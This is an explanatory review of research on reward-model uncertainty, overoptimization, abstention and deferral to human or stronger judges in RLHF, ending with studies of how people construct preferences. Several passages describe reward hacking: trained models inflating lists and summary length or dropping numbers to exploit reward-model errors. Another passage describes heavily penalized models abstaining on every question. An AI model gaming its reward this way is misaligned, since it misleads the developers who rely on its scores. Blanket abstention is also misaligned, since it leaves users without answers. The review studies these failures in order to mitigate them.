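The option a worst-case planner picks depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose an unknown weight is either +1 or −1, option A has 3 units of the attribute, and option B has 2. The worst cases are −3 and −2, so the planner picks B. If the programmer measures the attribute from A's level instead, A has 0 units and B has −1. The worst cases become 0 and −1, so the planner picks A, although neither option has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by measuring from the average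 features of the robot's behaviour on the expected terrain. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. A whole-route worst case protects the robot only if a single sampled set of weights is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

The method was tested on simulated maps. The expected terrain was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps replaced 5% of the cells with lava. In a simple version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, and the cautious robot avoided lava that a robot following the reward literally would enter. In another version, two sensors had always agreed on the expected terrain but disagreed about the lava cells. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

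A harder version removed the lava indicator and gave the robot 50 measurements of each cell. When Alice's reward function used the raw measurements, the cautious robot did almost as well as in the simple version. When the function used a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, all methods did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could label a lava cell as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the cautious robot's errors to the harder inference that classified terrain required, but the classifier also discards information, as a poor embedding does.

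The method's main drawback is that it treats good new options the same way as bad ones. If the unfamiliar cell contained gold worth 10, the table would be the same and the robot would still take the detour, giving up 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold", and they expected a remedy would involve asking the designer.

### Ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not end it

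*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models instead of one. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels, and in one version the researchers reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement between human labellers. They compared three rules for combining the five scores. The table applies each rule to a bad response that one model greatly overrates and a good response on which all five agree.

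| Rule | Bad response (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) | Good response (0.8 from all five) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average minus half the variance | −1.0 | 0.8 |

Of the three rules, only averaging picks the bad response. In the experiment, best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses caused no overoptimization under either cautious rule, but it did under averaging when the verdicts were noisy. All three rules beat a single reward model, raising the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean verdicts and about 75% with noisy ones. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

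Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also took a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses. With noisy verdicts, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training used only their average, but only about 20% when training also penalized the variance. Without the variance penalty, training evidently moved towards responses that some of the models overrated.

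Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

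Reward models built on the same language model tended to overrate the same outputs, so an ensemble works best when its members have different pretraining. When 3-billion-parameter reward models selected summaries, the choices of an ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. In reinforcement learning tests, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons detected more reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. A judge trained on the same feedback may therefore miss some of these errors.

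Even the best ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues documented five such cases, including these:

- In chatbot answers, lists rose from about 8% of responses to about 50%, although they had been equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the feedback.
- Reinforcement learning doubled the length of the Reddit summaries, although labellers had only slightly preferred longer ones.
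- When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong but less informative.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. The cautious rules lower a response's score when members disagree, so they help with an error that only some members make, like the overrated response in Coste and colleagues' setting, but not with an error that all members share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that measure how far a response lies from the feedback, such as the Gaussian processes of Chu and Ghahramani. Those methods would still need an embedding that places misleading responses far from the feedback.

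### No estimator is best in every setting

Coste and colleagues judged uncertainty estimates by what happened in training. *RewardUQ* tests the estimates directly and compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight lightly modified copies of a network, a Bayesian linear head, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to produce several scores. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested it on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

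They call a prediction confident if the two responses' ranges of plausible scores do not overlap. With β = 1, the familiar response in the earlier example has a range of 0.9 to 1.1 and the new one a range of 0.5 to 2.5, so a prediction that people prefer the new response would not count as confident. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

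T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident correct and confident incorrect predictions. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 60 of them confidently, and makes 10 of its 20 errors confidently. It scores 0.44. A second model gets 75 right, 55 of them confidently, and makes 4 of its 25 errors confidently. It scores 0.59, ranking higher despite being less accurate because its confidence is more trustworthy.

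Of the four methods, the Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the embedding fixed did much better when they started from a network already trained on about 26 million comparisons than when they started from a general language model. This makes sense because a fixed embedding limits what the uncertainty estimate can detect. Most earlier studies started from general models, so they probably underestimated what their methods could achieve.

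Larger starting models brought diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since confident errors did not fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose. The smallest models were less certain on average, but they were also slightly overconfident when they made a firm prediction. These results all concern predictions on a fixed set of comparisons, and the paper did not test whether a better score on its measure leads to better responses after training.

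### Models that predict their own spread

Some reward models output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) use the standard deviation to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the largest disagreement within an ensemble of such models to measure epistemic uncertainty. They filter out responses with high uncertainty instead of marking them down.

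Lou and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the right spread for its scores from the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, because the training signal for the spread averages to zero when the program draws random scores from the predicted distribution. Their conclusion is sound, but the signal is not zero. Suppose the average score gap between two responses is 0. With no spread, the loss is 0.69. If the gap is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the loss is either 0.31 or 1.31, which averages 0.81. More spread always raises the expected loss, so training would push the spread towards zero. Lou and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the distribution to people's numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness.

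Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn the spread from comparisons by averaging the predicted probability before taking the logarithm. In the same example, the average probability is 0.5 and the loss stays at 0.69, so the spread doesn't raise the loss. When a verdict contradicts a large score gap, more spread lowers the loss. But a single win rate doesn't determine both the spread and the gap. A gap of 1 with no spread and a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.8 both predict that the first response wins about 73% of the time.

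Their uncertainty estimate is the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of other responses. It was 48–110% higher on mathematics, legal questions and texts in Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat, so it rises with unfamiliar material. It also rises with disagreement in the training data. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training verdicts, the estimate rose until about half were reversed, then fell. A penalty based on this estimate would therefore mark down familiar responses to divisive questions as well as unfamiliar responses.

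In reinforcement learning, an ordinary reward model led to reward hacking after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five delayed it slightly. Sun and colleagues' model delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak, but did not prevent the decline. A reward model trained on the other half of the same feedback stood in for the true reward, so the test would have missed any errors common to both halves.

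The overlap measure makes a response that scores far above all the others look more certain. This may be a problem, because responses with extreme scores are the most likely to be overrated. For example, if two distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when their means are equal but only 0.14 when their means differ by 4.

### When is a penalty justified?

All these methods assume that uncertainty should count against a response, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify this. In the ideal solution to RLHF, a response's probability under the starting model is multiplied by exp(r/k), where r is the response's score and k is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose k = 1 and a response's true score is either 0.5 or 2.5, with equal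 probability. Averaging exp(r) over the two possibilities gives 6.9, the same as a known score of 1.93. The average score is 1.5, so on this Bayesian reading uncertainty raises the response's effective score.

A penalty appears if the developer instead imagines an adversary who can shift the probabilities towards low scores, at a cost that grows with the size of the shift. The effective score becomes

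−k × ln [average of exp(−r/k)]

which is 1.07 in the example. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two approaches give μ + σ²/(2k) and μ − σ²/(2k). A developer who trusted the estimated probabilities and cared only about the average result would use neither and would score the response at μ. The case for a penalty therefore rests on something else, such as the belief that a bad surprise does more harm than a good one brings benefit, or that the search will find errors the estimate has missed.

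The adversarial formula covers all three of Coste and colleagues' rules. It approaches the average score when k is large and the lowest score when k is close to zero, and it matches the variance penalty when the scores are normally distributed. With other distributions, the variance penalty can lower a score too much. For the new response that five models scored from 0.3 to 2.7, the exact formula with k = 0.1 gives an effective score of 0.46, while the variance penalty gives −3.3, far below any of the five models' scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five models, with a typical error of 71%.

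Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they stress that the penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses. If all the models make the same error, σ² is small and the formula returns nearly the full score. They also use the same k for caution and for distance from the starting model, which they call a simplification. A developer may well want to be cautious about uncertain scores while still letting the language model change a lot.

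### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction checks uncertainty intervals against held-out ratings instead of assuming how scores are distributed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to divide the range of possible ratings for each response into bands that are equally likely to contain the true rating. On a separate calibration set, they count how many adjacent bands it takes to include each response's actual rating, always using the narrowest run of bands. They find the number of bands that covers the actual rating for 90% of the calibration responses and use that number for every new response. The width of the resulting interval is the uncertainty estimate.

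To test the estimates, they measured how well each method predicted ratings for the half of the test responses to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half of the responses | Best earlier method | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
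| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Earlier methods already achieved most of the improvement over a random half. Pan and colleagues also propose using the intervals in GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each response with the others in its group. In their example, four responses have an average score of 9. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a padded one mistakenly scores 20. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so training discourages the good answer (−0.15) and encourages the padded one (+1.66).

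Their correction multiplies each value by a reliability weight that shrinks as the interval widens. Suppose the padded answer's score has a noise variance of 100 and the other three scores each have a variance of 1. The padded answer's value then falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the correction still measures every response against the unweighted average of 9, which the mistaken score has inflated, so the good answer's value remains negative, at about −0.22. Leaving unreliable scores out of the average would address this.

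The guarantee that at least 90% of intervals contain the true rating holds only if new responses come from the same source as the calibration set, and training the language model changes that source. If a search pushes answers to 2,000 words, intervals calibrated on answers of up to 500 words may contain the true rating far less often. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make their intervals unreliable, and their main experiments measure predictions on held-out ratings, not reward hacking during training. Restoring the guarantee would require new ratings of responses like those the language model now writes.

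## When to abstain and pass the judgement on

Lowering an uncertain option's score still leaves the judgement to the reward model. The model can instead abstain, either leaving the option unjudged or passing it to a person or a better judge. Asking another judge takes time and money, so the developer needs a rule for when to ask.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a program decides whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. Approving a harmful action costs 100, and asking a person costs 5. If p is the chance that the action is harmful, approving it has an expected cost of 100p. Assume for now that the person is always right. Asking is then cheaper when

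100p > 5, or p > 0.05

In general, the program should ask when the probability of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the loss from asking. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces this rule, known as Chow's rule, to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose the program can also reject actions, and rejecting a harmless one has a loss of 20. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, rejecting it has an expected loss of 20(1 − p). This is less than 5, the loss from asking, when p exceeds 0.75, so the program should ask only when p is between 0.05 and 0.75.

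The rule needs the true chance of error, but the program has only the model's estimate. If that estimate is 2% for a new kind of action and the true figure is 30%, the program approves the action at an expected loss of 30, when asking a question would have meant a loss of 5. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose the model's estimate is 2% for 1,000 familiar actions, where it is correct, and also for ten new ones, where the truth is 30%. Any threshold strict enough to make the program ask about the ten new actions would also make it ask about the 1,000 familiar ones.

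| Policy | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | 2,300 |
| Ask about everything | 5,050 |
| Ask only about the new actions | 2,050 |

A threshold on the reported figure can produce only the first two policies, because the model outputs the same number for every action. Checking a random sample would not expose the problem either, because the overall error rate is 2.3%, close to the reported 2%. If a search for high scores later raised the share of new actions to half, the error rate would be 16%, but the reported figure would still be 2%. The program needs a separate sign that an action is new, such as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

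### The other judge has to do better

Chow's rule in this form assumes the person is always right. If the person errs with probability q, and any wrong verdict carries a loss of 100, asking has an expected loss of 100q + 5. Asking is therefore better only when the program's error probability, p, exceeds q by more than 0.05. Research on learning to defer builds on this correction by training a program to decide which judge should handle each case.

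| Case | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of keeping the case | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two jokes a user will prefer | 40% | 40% | 40 | 45 |
| Whether a new tool will delete wanted files | 15% | 2% | 15 | 7 |
| Whether a spelling correction is right | 2% | 1% | 2 | 6 |

The model's uncertainty is highest for the jokes, but only the question about deleting files is worth passing to another judge. Much of the uncertainty about the jokes comes from inherent randomness (aleatoric uncertainty), which another judge can't remove.

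To learn a deferral rule, a developer needs past cases in which both judges gave verdicts and the truth later became known. The rule, like the reward model, has to extrapolate to options unlike those cases, so it can fail in the same places.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh set a demanding standard for a learner that can abstain. For each input, it must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer, and it must not abstain too often. They designed the framework for problems in which the learner's own choices affect the examples it meets later, as happens when a language model changes during RLHF.

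A linear model with exact answers meets this standard easily. Suppose an option's value is a weighted sum of ten attributes. The learner queries only when earlier answers don't determine a new option's value, and it needs at most ten queries, because ten independent answers determine all ten weights.

In other problems, forbidding mistakes can require many questions. Suppose one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct. The learner must ask whenever the remaining rules give different answers, and each question might eliminate only one rule, so the learner could need 1,023 questions. If it is allowed one mistake and finds out when it makes it, it can give the majority answer whenever 32 or fewer rules give a different one. It then needs at most 62 questions.

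Both guarantees fail if the correct rule is not among the candidates. In the earlier length example, a learner that considered only straight lines would greatly overrate the 2,000-word answer without asking.

*Reliable prediction* applies this approach to predicting human answers. The program uses a prediction when it should be reliable and otherwise asks a person, whose answer becomes training data. The essay also warns that active learning, in which the program picks questions for the information they provide, may lead it to ask people "weird" ones.

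### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Many options do not follow a simple formula. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that advice carries over to similar situations. Their agent faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. It never observes μ. The assumption, which they call local generalization, is that for any two situations x and y,

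|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in y)| ≤ L × distance between x and y

With L = 0.5, following advice from a situation 0.02 away adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe. GIFT's error bound relied on a similar assumption about rewards.

Local generalization is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about other sections from an answer in one. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. Each wrong guess adds only 0.000025 to the chance of catastrophe on average, but about 450,000 wrong guesses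 leave the agent with a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

So they add a second assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. Their algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, occasionally asking the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Before it acts, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation isn't similar enough, it asks the mentor. An agent about to approve a deletion therefore could not rely on a similar request that the mentor refused. As T grows, the rate of asking approaches zero, and so does the gap between the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

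Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to environments where each action affects what happens next and the agent must also earn rewards. They compare separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad state is penalized for every later step. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's. The rate of asking falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out the constants in the bound, a million steps give these rates:

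| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

The linear learner needed only ten questions for ten attributes because it assumed that the same weights apply everywhere. An agent that assumes only that nearby situations are alike has to ask in every neighbourhood, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is often in the thousands for the embeddings in reward models. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

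They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires perfect measurements of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different situations as nearly the same. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor's performance, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

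### Judges that escalate until one is confident

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a guarantee for language models that judge which of two responses is better. The user picks a target, such as 85% agreement with the majority of human labellers. The method tests the judge on about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. It starts by accepting only the most confident verdicts, and keeps lowering the confidence threshold as long as it can rule out that the judge misses the target.

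The program has to allow for luck in this test. With one judge and a target of 90%, 22 correct verdicts in a row are enough to accept a threshold. A judge that was right exactly 90% of the time would get 22 in a row with probability 0.9²², or 9.8%, just under the 10% risk of failure that Jung and colleagues allow.

If a judge is not confident enough, the program tries a stronger one, and it abstains if none of them is confident enough. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different calibration and test sets. For comparison, they also accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached the target, which is how Chow's rule would work with a perfectly calibrated judge.

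| Task and target | Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4's confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | Tested thresholds, three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4's confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Tested thresholds, three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking confidence at face value almost never worked for chatbot answers. The tested thresholds met the target about as often as the theory guarantees, but left more than a third of the comparisons without a verdict. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the chatbot verdicts, which kept costs down.

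The comparisons on which the program abstained were mostly harder to judge, but there is no sign that they were less familiar. When Jung and colleagues had several people judge a sample of them, an average of 81.5% sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% for comparisons the program had judged. Abstaining on divisive comparisons makes sense if the aim is to match the majority, but it doesn't show that the program would notice an unfamiliar response.

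The guarantee assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by calibrating on responses from some language models and testing on responses from others. The program still met every target from 70% to 90% in more than 90% of runs, though at a target of 85% it judged only 55.4% of comparisons. This is encouraging for responses from new models, but both sets contained chatbot answers to ordinary users' questions, so the test did not cover unfamiliar kinds of material. The guarantee also applies only to average agreement across the accepted comparisons. If the judge agrees with people on 86% of familiar comparisons and 50% of new ones, and 2% of the accepted comparisons are new, overall agreement is 85.3% and the program meets its target of 85%.

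### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

An uncertainty estimate based on distance from the training data should be better at detecting new responses. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model on 6,766 comparisons and gave it such an estimate. Their model scores each pair of responses directly, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave the level of individual scores undetermined. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging. They compared this method with sending DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

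| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

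The judge took slightly longer per call on the uncertain pairs. Even so, sending it 274 uncertain pairs from RewardBench gave slightly higher accuracy than sending it 1,270 random ones, in less than half the time.

Whether to send the remaining pairs to the judge depends on how many more errors it would correct per call. On RM-Bench, also sending the more confident 56% of pairs would correct roughly one error for every nine calls. On RewardBench, it would correct about one for every 80. If a wrong verdict costs 100 and a call costs 5, the extra calls are worthwhile only if they correct more than one error for every 20 calls. The developer should therefore send every pair on RM-Bench but not send the remaining pairs on RewardBench.

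The RewardBench results also illustrate the correction from learning to defer. On ordinary chat questions, the reward model was right 95.8% of the time and the judge 95.5%, so replacing the reward model with the judge would gain nothing. But sending the judge only the pairs the reward model was uncertain about raised accuracy to 98.3%, because the two made different mistakes. On safety questions, uncertainty routing did worse than random routing at the 42.5% setting (90.0% against 91.6%), possibly because the reward model was confident about pairs it had got wrong.

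Both benchmarks were separate from the training data, and average uncertainty was higher on them than on the training and validation data. This suggests that the uncertainty estimate detects unfamiliar material. However, the largest gains came in mathematics and code, where a judge that reasons at length has an advantage even on familiar problems. Testing the method with a reward model trained on plenty of mathematics would help to separate the effect of newness from that of difficulty. The method doesn't guarantee accuracy under distribution shift, because it sends more pairs to the judge only if the uncertainty estimate rises.

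Xu and colleagues also used the router in reinforcement learning, where the language model's responses become less like those in the feedback as training proceeds. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It won 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge. Random routing of a smaller share of pairs gave 26.5%, worse than no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

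### Asking before an action that can't be undone

An agent may be justified in asking a question at one step but not at another, even when the chance of error is the same. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 5. If undoing a mistaken edit carries a penalty of 3, asking is never worthwhile. If permanently deleting the wrong files carries a penalty of 100, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 5%. It should ask before deleting them, because afterwards an answer can only prevent later mistakes.

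An agent can also ask too early. Suppose its plan for tidying a disk has a 10% chance of deleting something the user wants, and it can look through the folder first with no downside. In 80% of cases it will find only temporary files, and the chance of a mistake falls to 1%. In the other 20% it will find photos, and the chance rises to 46%.

| When the agent asks | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never, or after deleting | 10 |
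| Before looking | 5 |
| After looking, and only if it finds photos | 1.8 |

Asking is most useful just before an irreversible step, when the agent has gathered all the information it can get on its own and the answer can still change what happens.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain that a confidence score at the end of a run comes too late because agents often make early, highly confident mistakes that nobody can reverse. Lin and colleagues propose assessing each moment by its "intervention advantage", which depends on whether a different step now would change the outcome. A run that is already beyond repair has a high chance of failure but a low intervention advantage.

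They also show that accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole run. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, the run succeeds 90% of the time if the failures always coincide, 81% if they are independent and 80% if they never coincide. In their experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A developer may therefore do better to make the agent ask before every deletion or payment than to rely on it to report doubt. A list of actions that require asking will still miss a new tool that does permanent damage in a way nobody expected.

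When continuing uses only computing time, it may be best to stop earlier. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply a version of Chow's rule at every point in a written solution to a mathematics problem. The model abstains as soon as its estimated chance of reaching the right answer falls below the value of the fallback, such as asking an expert. If the estimates are exact, this does at least as well as never abstaining. It can do worse than waiting until a fixed point, because a solution that looks hopeless sometimes turns out to be correct. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3, a small language model, normally solved 16%. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for simpler rules.

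### Training a model to abstain

In principle, a developer could tell a language model what a mistake costs and let it work out when to abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this with 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. These questions have known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference judgements. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds

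λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time, whatever penalty the prompt stated. With λ = 100, a model that always answers and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1, when abstaining on everything would score 0. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

Building the penalty into training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles with different values of λ.

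| λ in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% wrong, almost no abstention |
| 1 to 5 | Under 2% wrong, with abstention on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% wrong, with more abstention |
| 20 | Abstention on everything |

On harder mathematics problems, a larger model trained with λ = 10 gave wrong answers 2.75% of the time instead of 11.4%, but abstained on 34%. Mohamadi and colleagues also passed each abstention to a model trained with a lower penalty. On the puzzles, this gave 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 models per question. Asking the same model again after it abstained also helped, and raised one model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of that model's abstentions must therefore have depended on chance in how it reasoned.

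Bottman and Oblomkov's work suggests why the highest penalty led to total abstention. Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't affect training when the method compares each response with the group's average. The reward is then 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. With λ = 20, abstaining gets a higher average reward unless the model is right at least 95% of the time. Training therefore makes the model answer less often, which gives it fewer chances to improve its answers. It keeps answering only if its accuracy rises quickly enough. This may be what happened with λ = 10, where abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%.

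They tested this on grade-school mathematics with a model whose answers were initially right 70% of the time. Training never led the model to stop answering when "I don't know" earned less than 70% of the reward for a right answer. With higher rewards for "I don't know", the model ended some runs answering at most a fifth of the test problems. To prevent this, they reward attempts generously at first and reduce the reward once accuracy has improved. In a logic task with a similar reward, this kept the model attempting at least 67% of the relevant cases, compared with at most 47% when it trained on the final rewards from the start.

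Trained abstention can carry over to some new questions. After Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on one set of medical questions, higher penalties also led to fewer errors and more abstention on a second, unseen set. Both sets had answer keys, so training could reward correct answers and a test could check whether the abstentions were justified. A preference about an unfamiliar option has no answer key, so the developer would have to get the answers from people.

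## Asking people about an option they have never met

A program that abstains and asks a person relies on that person having a preference to report. This is a reasonable assumption for a familiar bus. But people may form a preference about a train line that doesn't exist yet, or a software tool that nobody has used, only when asked. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, and how the question is asked can change them.

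### The price of an unpleasant noise

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same about 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times for each length. After each answer, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the participant's price, the participant heard the noise and received the computer's price, so participants did best by answering truthfully.

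Participants whose first question mentioned 50 cents asked for an average of 59.60 cents, compared with 39.82 cents for those whose question mentioned 10 cents. Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor. All the participants had heard the noise, so they knew what they were pricing. The gap did not shrink over the nine trials. The 50-cent group missed more trials because they asked for too much, and they earned an average of $1.53, while the 10-cent group earned $2.16.

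Within each group, though, prices rose consistently with duration. Across all participants, they averaged 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60, and the ratios between these prices were about the same whichever anchor people had seen. An analyst who fitted a model to one group's answers would find that prices rose sensibly with duration, and would see no sign that their overall level depended on the irrelevant anchor.

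Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price they see falls inside that range, they have to decide somehow whether to pay it. That decision becomes a precedent, so later choices are consistent with it even if it was arbitrary. For example, a person who agrees to pay $25 for an average bottle of wine will then price a better bottle above $25.

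Arbitrary anchors affected the prices people asked for more than their comparisons with other experiences. In another experiment, 90 students turned three digits of their social security numbers into an anchor between $0 and $9.99. Those with high numbers asked for an average of $5.76 to hear a longer noise, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise among ten everyday annoyances, the anchor made no detectable difference. On average they put it between missing a bus by a few seconds and finding that the milk had gone off.

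An earlier question can also affect how people compare two options. In a further experiment, which involved no money, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and listening to the noise for various lengths of time. People would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if an earlier question had mentioned one minute of noise, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three minutes.

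Demand forecasters need people's answers mainly to set a new option's constant, which past choices can't supply. But these answers seem more reliable about differences within one kind of option than about that kind's overall level, which the constant has to capture.

### Does a random number really change what people want?

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, compared with 50% more in the original experiment. The 29% difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they removed the cap that the original analysis had put on answers above 100 cents. They could not compare the two sets of answers directly because the original data from this experiment no longer exist.

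The new result doesn't rule out a substantial effect either. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) points out that nearly half the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have little room to fall, and people tend to round them to the same few numbers. Duration also had a smaller effect in Bologna, and the anchor mattered about as much relative to duration as it had before.

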